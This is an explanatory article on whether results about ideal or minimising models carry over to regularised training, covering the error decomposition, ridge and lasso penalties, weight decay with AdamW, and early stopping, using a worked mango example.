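# Regularisation, overfitting and the "best" model: whether results about ideal models hold for regularised training

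## What "the best model" can mean

A *regulariser* is anything in training, other than fit to the data, that favours some models over others, such as a penalty on large parameters or stopping training early. Practitioners use regularisers mainly to reduce *overfitting*, which is fitting accidental patterns in the training examples that do not recur in new data. Almost all modern training involves some regulariser, intended or not.

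Much of the theory describes the model that fits best. A theorem may derive properties of the minimiser of some loss, and informal arguments about AI systems often go from what would score best to what training will produce. But training returns a different model, so the conclusion may not apply. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) describes a general version of this problem, in which idealised theory has precise assumptions, such as infinite width or noiseless labels, but its consequences for finite modern systems are often left implicit. With regularised training, an even earlier problem is that "the best model" has at least five meanings.

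### One task and its losses

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates the basic terms with a shopper at the Groningen market who wants to know whether a mango is good before buying it. The shopper has two measurements, colour (from 0, dark green, to 1, dark brown) and softness (from 0, rock hard, to 1, mushy), and a record of mangoes already bought and tasted. Suppose the record covers sixteen mangoes. A *model* is any rule that turns the two measurements into a prediction, which here is the probability that the mango is good.

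*Loss* measures how badly a prediction matches the outcome. Sterkenburg and colleagues count wrong answers, but squared error is easier to work with mathematically because it changes smoothly as the model changes. If the model outputs 0.8 and the mango is good (outcome 1), the loss is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If the mango is bad (outcome 0), the loss is 0.64. The *training loss* is the average loss over the sixteen tasted mangoes, and the *population loss* is the expected loss on a fresh mango from the same source. Many papers call the training loss the empirical risk and the population loss the expected or true risk. The shopper can compute the training loss exactly but can only estimate the population loss, for instance by keeping some tasted mangoes out of training and scoring the model on them.

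The words "from the same source" matter. A new supplier means a new population loss, and perhaps a different best model.

Minimising the training loss over every possible rule would not ensure that the shopper predicts well on new examples. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) describes a rule that fits the data perfectly by memorising the training examples, but answers arbitrarily everywhere else. Training therefore chooses from a *model class*, a restricted set of models. Suppose the shopper uses weighted sums: prediction = w₁ × colour + w₂ × softness + b. (This is crude, since the sum can fall below 0 or above 1.) The numbers w₁, w₂ and b are the parameters, and each setting of them is one model. In a neural network, the class contains every function that some setting of the connection weights produces.

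### Five candidates

"The best model" can mean the best predictor of any kind, which statisticians call the Bayes optimal predictor. For each combination of colour and softness, it outputs the true share of such mangoes that are good. It still incurs some loss, because two mangoes of the same colour and softness can taste different. In this example, its population loss is 0.10 (this and all later mango losses are invented for illustration). Nobody can compute this predictor without knowing the true distribution.

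The best model in the class is the weighted sum with the lowest population loss, assumed here to be 0.12. Even this model misses part of the pattern, because good mangoes are somewhere between hard and mushy, while a weighted sum can only rise or only fall as softness increases. "The ideal model" can mean either this model or the Bayes optimal predictor, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

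The training-loss minimiser is the weighted sum that best fits the sixteen tasted mangoes. It also fits the few that were flukes, so its population loss is higher, say 0.15. There may be several minimisers, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, notes that the instruction to minimise training error does not determine which one to choose. His classical guarantees hold for any choice, but a large network can have very many settings that fit the training data equally well and behave differently on new data.

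The penalised optimum minimises training loss + λ × penalty. The penalty is usually the sum of the squared parameters, and λ, which is zero or more, sets its weight. Bottou and colleagues describe the usual way to choose λ, which is to solve the problem on the training data for several values of λ and keep the solution that does best on separate validation data. We assume that the shopper's penalised optimum has a population loss of 0.13.

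The fifth candidate is the model that training actually returns. Training is a finite computation, and it usually ends near the minimum of its objective rather than at it. If the shopper minimises plain training loss and stops slightly short, the returned model might have a population loss of 0.16. This last model has been hard to analyse theoretically. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the analyses it reviews into three approaches, two of which assume that training finds an exact minimiser of the training loss. The third analyses the training algorithm itself, but its main guarantees apply to a special architecture of parallel sub-networks trained with a constrained form of gradient descent.

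### Splitting the excess error

How much worse is the returned model than the best predictor of any kind, and why? Bottou and Bousquet (2008), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the difference into three parts, each measured in population loss and averaged over the random draw of the training set. With the shopper's invented figures:

| Part | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
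| Approximation error | best in the class against best of any kind | 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02 |
| Estimation error | training-loss minimiser against best in the class | 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.03 |
| Optimisation error | returned model against training-loss minimiser | 0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01 |

The parts add up to the full excess of 0.06, and they are reduced in different ways. A larger class lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, more data lowers the estimation error, and longer computation brings the returned model closer to the minimiser. Bottou and Bousquet argue that minimising the training loss precisely is often not worthwhile. The training loss only approximates the population loss, so a learner with limited computing time may do better to minimise roughly and use the time saved to process more examples.

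Optimisation error can also be negative. Bottou and colleagues observe that stopping before the minimum often gives a better population loss. If the shopper's early stop had produced 0.14 instead of 0.16, the third part would be −0.01. Jiao and colleagues instead measure optimisation error in *training* loss, where it can never fall below zero. They bound the excess by the sum of the approximation error, twice the largest gap between training and population loss anywhere in the class, and this optimisation error. For a fixed class, stopping training sooner can only raise this bound, even when it improves the model.

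The same split has shaped the planning of large language models. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced the model Chinchilla, measured loss by how little probability a model gave to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in real text. They merged estimation and optimisation error into one term, on the ground that training typically makes a single pass over the data and so never reaches the training-loss minimiser at all. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens they fitted

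loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The constant 1.69 estimates the loss of the best predictor of any kind. For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, the formula gives about 1.69 + 0.16 + 0.28 = 2.13, so by this estimate most of the loss comes from unpredictability in the text itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) keeps all three parts and pairs approximation with model size, estimation with the number of tokens, and optimisation with the training recipe.

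The formula describes past runs better than it predicts larger ones. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, refitted it to the runs in the original data that used less compute. Its predictions deteriorated on runs that used more, the largest of which used 50 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Their replacement formula models training step by step. Besides irreducible and approximation error, it has one term for how far training still has to go and another for the noise of learning from small batches. In their experiments it extrapolated better, at compute budgets up to 1,000 times those of the runs they fitted. This is some evidence that the returned model needs its own description, and that treating it as a slightly inexact minimiser misses some of what determines its loss.

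Two models can also have similar losses but make different predictions. Under squared error, a model's excess loss over the best predictor of any kind equals the mean squared difference between their outputs. The shopper's returned model has an excess of 0.06, so its outputs differ from that predictor's by √0.06, or about 0.24, in root mean square. A small excess therefore means that the outputs are close on average, though perhaps not on rare kinds of mango. No such rule links the returned model to the training-loss minimiser. Their population losses differ by only 0.01, but they lie at distances of 0.20 and 0.17 from the best weighted sum, possibly on opposite sides of it, so their outputs could differ by as much as 0.37. A bound on the minimiser's population loss applies to the returned model with 0.01 added, but a claim about what the minimiser predicts for a given mango may not apply.

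### Why a worse fit can predict better

By definition, the penalised optimum cannot have a lower training loss than the training-loss minimiser, but it can have a lower population loss. For any model, population loss equals training loss plus the gap between the two. Suppose the shopper's minimiser has a training loss of 0.09 and a population loss of 0.15, a gap of 0.06, while the penalised optimum has losses of 0.10 and 0.13, a gap of 0.03. The penalty raises the training loss by 0.01 but shrinks the gap by 0.03. A penalty helps whenever it shrinks the gap by more than it raises the training loss, which can happen because keeping the weights small limits how closely the model can fit chance patterns in the training data.

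A very large λ would push the weights almost to zero, leaving the shopper with a model whose predictions barely depend on the mango. A well-chosen λ still cannot bring the loss below 0.12, because the penalised optimum is a weighted sum and no weighted sum has a lower loss. If the shopper could taste unlimited mangoes, the training loss would equal the population loss, and the penalty could only leave the result unchanged or make it worse. The penalty can therefore reduce population loss only because data are finite.

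Bottou and Bousquet explain in a footnote how penalties fit into their error split. Instead of adding a penalty, one can minimise training loss among models whose penalty is at most some limit c, and a suitable λ gives the same solution. A heavier penalty then amounts to a smaller class of models, with more approximation error and less estimation error. However, the match between c and λ depends on the training sample, so a theorem about a class fixed in advance does not automatically cover training with a λ fixed in advance. Bottou and Bousquet left extending their analysis to penalised objectives for later work.

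A weight penalty is an *explicit* regulariser because it is a term in the training objective. An *implicit* regulariser has no such term and arises from the training procedure, for example from when training stops or the route the optimiser takes. In their lecture slides *Regularization*, Jeong and Han quote a narrower textbook definition, which includes only changes intended to reduce error on new data. Intention doesn't affect whether a result carries over, because an accidental preference changes the selected model just as a deliberate one does.

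### Gradient descent in outline

Most large models get their parameters from *gradient descent* or a variant of it. The procedure starts from some setting of the parameters and computes the gradient of the training loss, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter grows. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats:

new w = old w − η × (gradient at old w).

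The step size η is also called the learning rate. *Stochastic* gradient descent estimates the gradient from one randomly chosen example, or a small batch, so each step takes little computation but is noisy. In Bottou and Bousquet's comparison, the stochastic methods were the worst at minimising training loss but gave the best population loss for a fixed computing time.

Suppose a model has a single parameter w, and its training loss rises from its minimum at ŵ as (h/2)(w − ŵ)², where the curvature h measures how sharply the loss rises. The gradient is h(w − ŵ), so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w − ŵ by 1 − ηh. After t steps, w − ŵ is (1 − ηh)^t times its original value, and it shrinks towards zero as t grows if ηh is between 0 and 2.

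With several parameters, squared error and weighted sums still give an exact bowl, but its curvature differs by direction. Each direction is a particular combination of parameters and has its own shrinking factor. If η = 0.5 and two directions have curvatures 1 and 0.01, then after ten steps about 0.1% of the original distance remains in the steep direction and about 95% in the shallow one. Stopping the run there leaves the shallow combination of parameters mostly unfitted, even though the steep one is nearly finished.

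Calculations of this kind are exact for the shopper's weighted sums. The training loss of a neural network is not a single bowl, and Bottou and colleagues call it intractable to minimise exactly. A bowl is often a fair approximation near a minimum, so for a network these calculations are at best a rough guide to what happens there.

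## How a weight penalty changes the model that is selected

*Ridge regression* fits a weighted sum by minimising the squared error plus a penalty, the sum of the squared weights. A short calculation gives the penalty's exact effect on each coefficient.

### Ridge regression

Suppose the mango shopper records colour and softness as deviations from their averages, and leaves the constant b out of the penalty. Both measurements rise as a mango ripens, so they are correlated. The calculation is easier with two uncorrelated combinations, ripeness = (colour + softness)/√2 and contrast = (colour − softness)/√2. Each combination is a direction in the data, and the variance along it is its *eigenvalue*, s. If each measurement has a variance of 0.05 and their correlation is 0.8, then s is 0.09 for ripeness and 0.01 for contrast.

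Let ŵ be the coefficient that fits the training data best along one of these directions. Moving it to some other value w raises the average squared error by s(w − ŵ)², whatever the other coefficient is. The penalty also splits into one term per direction, because rotating the axes leaves a sum of squares unchanged. Each coefficient therefore minimises

s(w − ŵ)² + λw²

on its own. The derivative, 2s(w − ŵ) + 2λw, is zero when

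w = s/(s + λ) × ŵ.

With λ = 0.01, the ripeness coefficient keeps 90% of its fitted value and the contrast coefficient only 50%. Like early stopping, ridge regression changes the fit most in the directions where the data vary least.

The data also determine the coefficient least precisely in those directions. With n examples and noise of variance σ², ŵ scatters around the true coefficient with variance σ²/(ns), which is nine times as large for contrast as for ripeness. Shrinking reduces this scatter but systematically pulls the coefficient towards zero. For a single direction with true coefficient w\*, the λ that best balances these two errors is σ²/(nw\*²), which falls towards zero as n grows. Because w\* isn't known in advance, λ is usually chosen by a search on validation data.

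### Absolute values and priors

A penalty on the absolute values of the weights, known as the *lasso*, has a different effect. For a single weight, minimising s(w − ŵ)² + λ|w| moves the fitted weight ŵ towards zero by λ/(2s), or sets it to exactly zero if it was closer than that. If s = 0.05 and λ = 0.02, the shift is 0.2, so a fitted weight of 1 becomes 0.8 and a fitted weight of 0.15 becomes 0. With the same numbers, the squared penalty multiplies both weights by 0.71, giving 0.71 and 0.11. The slope of w² shrinks to zero as w approaches zero, so the squared penalty pushes small weights only weakly, whereas the slope of |w| has the same size at any distance from zero. The lasso therefore tends to return models in which some inputs have no effect.

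Bayesian statisticians interpret a penalty as a *prior*, a probability distribution describing beliefs about the weights before seeing the data. Suppose the noise is normal with variance σ² and each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance τ². Then the most probable weights, given the data, are the ridge solution with λ = σ²/(nτ²). For sixteen mangoes and a noise variance of 0.10, λ = 0.01 corresponds to a prior standard deviation of about 0.8. The lasso corresponds to a Laplace prior, which is sharply peaked at zero.

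Interpreting the penalty as a prior has limits. A fixed prior implies a λ that falls as 1/n, so someone who keeps λ constant while collecting data is in effect narrowing the prior. The penalised optimum is also only the peak of the posterior distribution, and can be unrepresentative of the rest of it. For example, under a Laplace prior, the posterior probability that a weight is exactly zero is zero, yet the peak often lies there.

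### Tie-breaker or trade-off

Suppose the shopper has two colour sensors that gave the same reading for every mango in the record. The training loss then depends only on the sum of the two colour weights. If the best sum is 1, every pair with that sum, such as (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) or (−3, 4), minimises the objective when λ = 0. The direction in which the weights differ has s = 0, so its ridge factor is 0/(0 + λ), which is zero for every positive λ. Along the direction of the sum, the factor approaches 1 as λ shrinks. The ridge solution therefore approaches (0.5, 0.5), the exact fit with the smallest penalty.

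In this limit the penalty is a *tie-breaker* that only determines which of the best-fitting models is returned. The choice can still greatly affect later predictions. If one sensor later drifts by 0.1, the prediction of the model (0.5, 0.5) changes by 0.05, while that of (−3, 4) changes by 0.3 or 0.4. Deep networks can behave similarly. *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap* (2021) describes the limit for deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinear steps between them. If an exact fit exists, the optimum approaches the exact fit with the smallest penalty as the penalty's weight goes to zero.

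When λ is not negligible, the penalised optimum has smaller weights but fits the training data less well. Its penalised loss is no higher than that of any training-loss minimiser, so its training loss exceeds the minimum by at most λ times that minimiser's penalty. This bound holds for any type of model, but it limits only the loss, not the change in the weights. In the ridge example, halving a contrast coefficient of 1 raises the training loss by only 0.0025.

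If the weight penalty only breaks ties between models that minimise the training loss, a theorem about every minimiser also covers the selected model, but a theorem about one particular minimiser may not. When the penalty is traded off against the training loss, the selected model usually does not minimise that loss, so theorems about minimisers do not directly cover it.

### Is a penalty the same as a constraint?

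Bottou and Bousquet treated a penalty as interchangeable with a limit on complexity, as do textbooks such as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), which explains weight decay as keeping the squared size of the weights below some radius. One direction of this equivalence always holds, because every penalised optimum also minimises training loss under some limit on complexity. If the penalised optimum has complexity c, no model of complexity c or less can have a lower training loss, since it would then also have a lower penalised score.

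The converse can fail. Suppose training can return only three models, A, B and C, with these losses and complexities:

| Model | Loss | Complexity | Score at λ = 0.001 | Score at λ = 1/300 | Score at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 10 | 0.110 | 0.133 | 0.200 |
| B | 0.12 | 4 | 0.124 | 0.133 | 0.160 |
| C | 0.115 | 8 | 0.123 | 0.142 | 0.195 |

Suppose models A, B and C have complexities 10, 4 and 8, and B's loss is 0.02 higher than A's, while C's is 0.015 higher than A's. If training selects the model with the lowest value of loss + λ × complexity, it selects A until λ reaches 0.02/6, or about 0.0033, and B from then on, so the selected complexity jumps from 10 to 4. No value of λ selects C, because C beats A only when λ is above 0.0075 and beats B only when λ is below 0.00125. Yet C is the best model under the constraint "complexity at most 8".

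This happens because C lies above the straight line between A and B. At complexity 8, the loss on this line is 0.107, while C's loss is 0.115. If loss and complexity were both *convex* functions of the weights, C could not be the best model under the constraint. Convexity means that averaging the weights of two models gives a model whose loss and complexity are no higher than the same averages of theirs. Averaging the weights of A and B in the proportions two-thirds to one-third would then give a model with a complexity of at most 8 and a loss of at most 0.107, which is lower than C's.

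Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, state the general result that, in a convex problem, the constrained optimum also minimises the penalised objective if the constraint has a Lagrange multiplier (the rate at which the best loss falls as the limit loosens) and λ equals it. Ridge regression meets these conditions for any positive limit on the weights. In non-convex problems, penalties reach only the points of the trade-off curve on its lower convex envelope, the shape of a string pulled tight beneath the curve.

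Their continuous counterexample is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε < 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. The penalised objective, cos x + λ sin x, has its minimum at π/2 when λ < 1 and at 0 when λ > 1. If λ equals the Lagrange multiplier, arcsin ε is a stationary point of the penalised objective, but it is the maximum, so gradient descent starting from nearby would move away from it.

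Neural networks are non-convex in their weights, and averaging the weights of two good networks can give a bad one. This doesn't prove that the trade-off curve of a given network is non-convex. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking this would mean solving the constrained problem first. They criticise the use of penalties for non-negotiable requirements such as safety limits, but accept that a penalty may suit a quantity that is only a soft preference. Results that hold for every constrained optimum carry over to every penalised optimum, but a claim that some λ will produce the best model of a given size needs convexity or a separate argument.

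### Penalising weights is not penalising functions

A weight penalty depends on a model's parameters, but people usually care about the function those parameters compute. Many parameter settings can compute the same function, and training with a penalty favours the one with the smallest penalty. That smallest penalty is therefore the effective penalty on the function, and some papers call it the function's *representation cost*.

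Suppose a model multiplies its input by w, but stores w as a product of two weights, u × v. Doubling u and halving v leaves the function unchanged. For a given w, the sum u² + v² is smallest when u and v both have size √|w|, which makes the sum 2|w|. A squared penalty on u and v is therefore equivalent to an absolute-value penalty on w. *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization* (2016) uses this to compute the lasso for linear regression, and proves that any local minimum of the factorised problem gives a lasso solution, even though that problem is not convex.

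*Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) extends the argument to D factors, for which the smallest penalty is D|w|^(2/D). To see what this does, compare putting a total effect of 1 into one product with splitting it into two halves:

| How each weight is stored | One weight of 1 | Two weights of 0.5 | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 1 | 0.5 | splitting |
| Two factors | 2 | 2 | equal |
| Three factors | 3 | 3.78 | concentrating |

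The same squared penalty can favour spreading an effect over many inputs or concentrating it in a few, depending only on how the model parameterises its weights.

The matrix version of this result concerns *rank*. A matrix stretches its inputs by various amounts along perpendicular directions. These amounts are its singular values, and the rank is the number that are not zero. A low-rank matrix passes on only a few combinations of its inputs. For a linear network of depth L that computes the matrix A, *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) gives the smallest sum of squared weights as

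L × (s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …),

where s₁, s₂ and so on are now the singular values of A. At depth 2 this is twice the sum of the singular values, known as the *nuclear norm*, which is convex and tends to produce low-rank solutions much as the lasso produces zeros. Beyond depth 2 the cost is non-convex, so training may stop at a local minimum whose rank is higher than necessary. As L grows, s^(2/L) approaches 1 for every nonzero singular value, and the sum in brackets approaches the rank itself. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) accordingly describes depth as moving the penalty from the nuclear norm towards rank minimisation. It also finds that the costs of deep networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero, scale with the same 2/L power.

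Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain products of this kind. Their attention layers, which control how much each token draws on the others, multiply two weight matrices with nothing nonlinear in between. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) proves that local minima under squared penalties on the two factors are also minima under a nuclear-norm penalty on the product. In its experiments, training attention layers with weight decay significantly reduced their rank. The experiments also showed that low rank can harm language modelling, and that giving attention layers a separate decay setting had advantages.

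The size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. In the language models of *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), the default decay coefficient of 0.1 left the attention products near full rank, while a coefficient of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of one, the product of the key and query matrices. The theorem alone is therefore not enough to conclude that a typical language model has low-rank attention.

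Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, measured the effective rank of individual weight matrices in four kinds of network, trained on image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. Effective rank is low when a few singular values make up most of the total. More weight decay lowered it in all four, and too much made the weights collapse towards zero. Moderate decay sometimes improved performance. These networks include nonlinear steps, so the formula for linear networks does not strictly apply to their weight matrices. Effective rank also fell without weight decay in one small experiment on *grokking* (a late jump in test performance, covered in a later section), so decay is not the only cause of low rank.

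#### Normalisation layers

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's outputs to a standard mean and variance. Multiplying all the weights that feed such a layer by the same positive number then does not change what the network computes. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) concludes that a squared penalty on these weights therefore does not favour simpler functions. Scaling the weights down makes the penalty arbitrarily small for any function, so every function has a representation cost of zero, and the penalty cannot select even among functions that fit the data equally well.

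The weight penalty still affects training by changing the effective learning rate. Halving the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖, doubles the gradient, so each step is four times as large relative to the weights. The effective learning rate is therefore η/‖w‖², where η is the nominal learning rate.

The length settles where two effects balance. The gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, since changing the length alone does nothing to the loss. A step of relative size ρ therefore multiplies the squared length by 1 + ρ², by Pythagoras. A penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², where the half is a convention that removes a factor of 2, makes each gradient step also multiply the weights by 1 − ηλ, which multiplies the squared length by about 1 − 2ηλ. The two cancel when ρ = √(2ηλ), the effective learning rate that *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) reports. With η = 0.1 and λ =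 0.0005, each step moves the weights by about 1% of their length. (van Laarhoven prints √(η/λ) for the effective rate under plain gradient descent, but the paper's own formula for the weight length implies a rate proportional to √(ηλ).)

van Laarhoven tested the idea with a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Test error depended mainly on the combination of η and λ that sets the effective learning rate. When van Laarhoven reset the weights to length 1 after every step, changing λ made almost no difference unless λ was large. The argument covers only weights that feed a normalisation layer, and a penalty on other weights, such as those of an unnormalised final layer, can still change the function.

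### Weight decay under Adam

*Weight decay* shrinks the parameters a little at each training step. For plain gradient descent it is the same as a squared penalty, because the gradient of (λ/2)w² is λw, and subtracting the learning rate η times that multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ. But large language models are usually trained with variants of Adam, an optimiser that keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, so that all parameters move at similar speeds.

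If the penalty's gradient is included in the gradient Adam averages, Adam also divides it by the typical size of that weight's gradients. A weight whose gradients are typically 100 times as large as another's then shrinks 100 times more slowly relative to its size. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proposed AdamW, which applies the shrinkage separately, after the division, so that all weights decay at the same rate. In the paper's image-classification experiments, AdamW reduced test error by about 15% relative to Adam with a squared penalty.

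Loshchilov and Hutter also proved that when an optimiser scales different parameters' gradients differently, no squared penalty with a single coefficient reproduces decoupled weight decay. If the scaling were fixed, AdamW would correspond to a penalty with a separate coefficient for each weight, larger where gradients are larger. But Adam's scaling changes at every step, so this description holds for only one step at a time.

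A simplified optimiser shows where AdamW tends to end up. Suppose each weight moves by a fixed amount against the sign of its gradient g, and also decays:

new w = (1 − ηλ) × old w − η × sign(g).

Under the sign-based rule with decay coefficient λ, a weight w with gradient g stops moving only if λw = −sign(g), which puts it at 1/λ or −1/λ, or if g is zero and w lies between those limits. Under a squared penalty, it would instead stop where λw = −g, so the size of the gradient would determine how much the weight shrinks. The decay in the sign-based rule doesn't change a weight's final value unless the weight reaches the limit. For example, if the best fit for a single weight is 1, a coefficient of 0.1 sets the limit at 10 and the weight still ends at 1, but a coefficient of 2 sets the limit at 0.5 and the weight ends there.

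Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved a version of this for AdamW itself. If AdamW converges, it converges to a stationary point of the original loss under the constraint that no weight exceeds 1/λ in absolute value. For a convex loss, that point is the constrained minimum. The proof does not show that AdamW converges, and it assumes that every step uses the whole dataset, that the learning rate never rises and sums to infinity over the steps, and that AdamW averages gradients over a period no longer than the one it uses for squared gradients (β₁ ≤ β₂).

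Xie and Li's experiments with a small two-layer transformer show when the 1/λ limit on the largest weight holds before convergence. With λ set to 1 or 2, the largest weight settled below the limit when β₁ and β₂ were equal, and also with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. With the common default of β₂ = 0.999, it exceeded the limit because the squared-gradient average adapted too slowly for the amount of decay. They also expect weights to stay below the limit when gradients are very noisy. Noise inflates the typical gradient size by which Adam divides, so the average push on a weight is weaker and decay keeps the weight smaller.

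Neither description is exact for large-scale training, which uses small, noisy batches. Applying a theorem about the minimum of loss plus a squared penalty to a model trained with AdamW requires further argument. Looser tendencies can still hold when the optimiser changes. For example, Yunis used AdamW for three of the four kinds of network, and more decay also lowered the effective rank of those networks.

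### Convergence and stability

Practitioners often use weight decay because it seems to make training behave better, apart from its effect on which model is selected. Three papers from 2026 examine parts of this belief.

Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks*, studied full-batch gradient descent with weight decay on a broad family of networks, under squared error. They proved that training enters a neighbourhood of the models with zero training loss, where the training loss is at most proportional to the square of the learning rate. Their main assumption is that a set of zero-loss models separates the starting point from the region around the origin. Weight decay pulls the weights towards the origin, so training has to cross this set, and with small steps it cannot do so without coming close to a zero-loss model. The network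 must also have a layer with more parameters than there are numbers in the training inputs.

This result covers a stretch of training during which the weights are close to *unpenalised* minimisers. The weights may move away later, so the result does not show that training ends at the penalised optimum. Weight decay helps here by moving the weights through parameter space. How often real networks satisfy the separation assumption is unknown.

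Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with learning rate η diverges once the curvature exceeds 2/η. When training neural networks, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, a regime called the *edge of stability*. A penalty with coefficient γ adds γ to every curvature, so one would expect the sharpness of the unpenalised loss to level off at 2/η − γ.

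That prediction failed for a two-layer network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With η = 0.02 and γ = 0.02, the predicted sharpness was 99.98, but sharpness levelled off at about 80. The loss still rose on many steps, so training was at the edge of stability even though sharpness seemed low enough for stable training. In convolutional networks, sharpness still reached about 2/η, but weight decay damped its oscillations. Decay slowed the rise in sharpness in both kinds of network. Saether and colleagues propose that the pull towards the origin can itself reduce sharpness, and that in the two-layer network it became strong enough to offset the usual rise. They used small networks and full-batch gradient descent, so the numbers may not transfer to large models trained with AdamW.

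*When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (Amin, Chang and Khanna, 2026) derives an exact rule for the effective learning rate of weights that feed normalisation layers. Each step multiplies this rate by B/(1 + ρ²), where ρ is again the relative size of the step and B depends only on the learning rate and decay settings. When both are constant, B = 1/(1 − ηλ)², which is slightly above 1. The effective rate therefore grows when steps are small and shrinks when they are large, and the balance point is the √(2ηλ) found above.

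Training may not stay at that balance. Amin and colleagues solved a noiseless regression model with normalisation and found its balance point unstable for every constant setting. As the fit improves, the gradient shrinks and the effective rate grows unchecked until the steps become too large and the fit worsens. This cycle then repeats. Noisy gradients do not vanish in this way, which may be why experiments with small batches can show a steady balance. A schedule that lowers the learning rate can bring B below 1, and the effective rate must then fall. When Amin and colleagues controlled B directly in real networks, accuracy peaked sharply near the boundary between growth and shrinkage. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) recommends lowering the decay coefficient in proportion to the learning rate, which kept weight and gradient sizes more stable and improved performance.

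## How early stopping changes the model that is selected

For least squares, early stopping has an exact formula that resembles the one for ridge regression. Take half the average squared error as the loss, so that the curvature along a direction equals its eigenvalue s. Each step of gradient descent then multiplies the distance to the fitted coefficient ŵ by 1 − ηs. If the steps are very small, only the total time matters, which is t = η × the number of steps. A run that starts from zero reaches

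w = (1 − e^(−ts)) × ŵ

after time t. Ridge regression gives s/(s + λ) × ŵ, as the previous section derived. The natural way to match the two is λ = 1/t. For t = 10 and λ = 0.1, the fractions are:

| Eigenvalue s | Fraction fitted by time t | Fraction kept by ridge | λ that would make ridge match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.909 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

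Early stopping and ridge shrink the coefficients in weak directions by almost the same amount. In strong directions, ridge still removes 9% of the coefficient, while the stopped run has fitted practically all of it. The unfitted share is e^(−ts) for the stopped run and 1/(1 + ts) for ridge, and the exponential falls much faster as ts grows.

No single λ reproduces the stopped model, as the last column shows. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that the stopped model exactly minimises the average squared error plus a squared penalty whose coefficient in each direction is s/(e^(ts) − 1). These coefficients depend on the training inputs but not on the outcomes, and they shrink as training continues. A result that holds for every squared penalty of this kind therefore applies to early stopping, but a result about plain ridge regression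 may not.

Early stopping also corresponds to a different prior from ridge regression, one in which the true coefficients tend to be larger in directions where the inputs vary more. Ridge regression's prior is the same in every direction. At t = 10, the standard deviation of the early-stopping prior is about 46 times as large in a direction with s = 1 as in one with s = 0.01.

The model that early stopping selects also depends on the starting weights, because early stopping keeps the weights near where they started, whereas a weight penalty pulls them towards zero. In the example of the two identical colour sensors, ridge regression with a small λ gives weights close to (0.5, 0.5). Gradient descent from (2, 0) converges to (1.5, −0.5), because the difference between the weights doesn't affect the predictions and so training doesn't change it. The results below assume that the weights start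 at zero.

### How far a stopped run can fall behind ridge regression

Stopping early has the same two effects on accuracy as a penalty. If w\* is the true coefficient, its expected squared error after time t is

w\*² e^(−2ts) + (σ²/(ns)) (1 − e^(−ts))².

The error caused by the pull towards the starting point falls as training continues, while the error caused by noise in the data rises. Their sum typically falls and then rises again, which is why stopping early can help.

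Ali and colleagues compared this error with that of ridge regression at λ = 1/t. With x = ts, the unfitted share e^(−x) is never larger than ridge's 1/(1 + x), so the stopped run never pulls the coefficients further towards zero than ridge does. The fitted share 1 − e^(−x) is at most 1.2985 times ridge's x/(1 + x), so the noise term is at most 1.2985², or about 1.69, times as large. The stopped run's total error in the coefficients is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, for any true coefficients, inputs and stopping time.

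This result assumes the outcomes are a weighted sum of the inputs plus uncorrelated noise of constant variance. It also holds for prediction error at the training inputs. For fresh inputs, Ali and colleagues proved the bound only on average over true coefficients with the same variance in every direction. Under that assumption, if each method uses its best setting, the stopped run's average error is between 1 and 1.22 times ridge's.

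The gap can be much smaller in practice. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 inputs, the best stopped run's error was only 0.4% higher than the best ridge solution's. But the theorem limits only how much worse early stopping can be than ridge regression. It doesn't rule out ridge regression being far worse than early stopping. It also compares expected errors, so the two models may still give different predictions for a particular mango.

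### Does a penalty or an early stop predict better?

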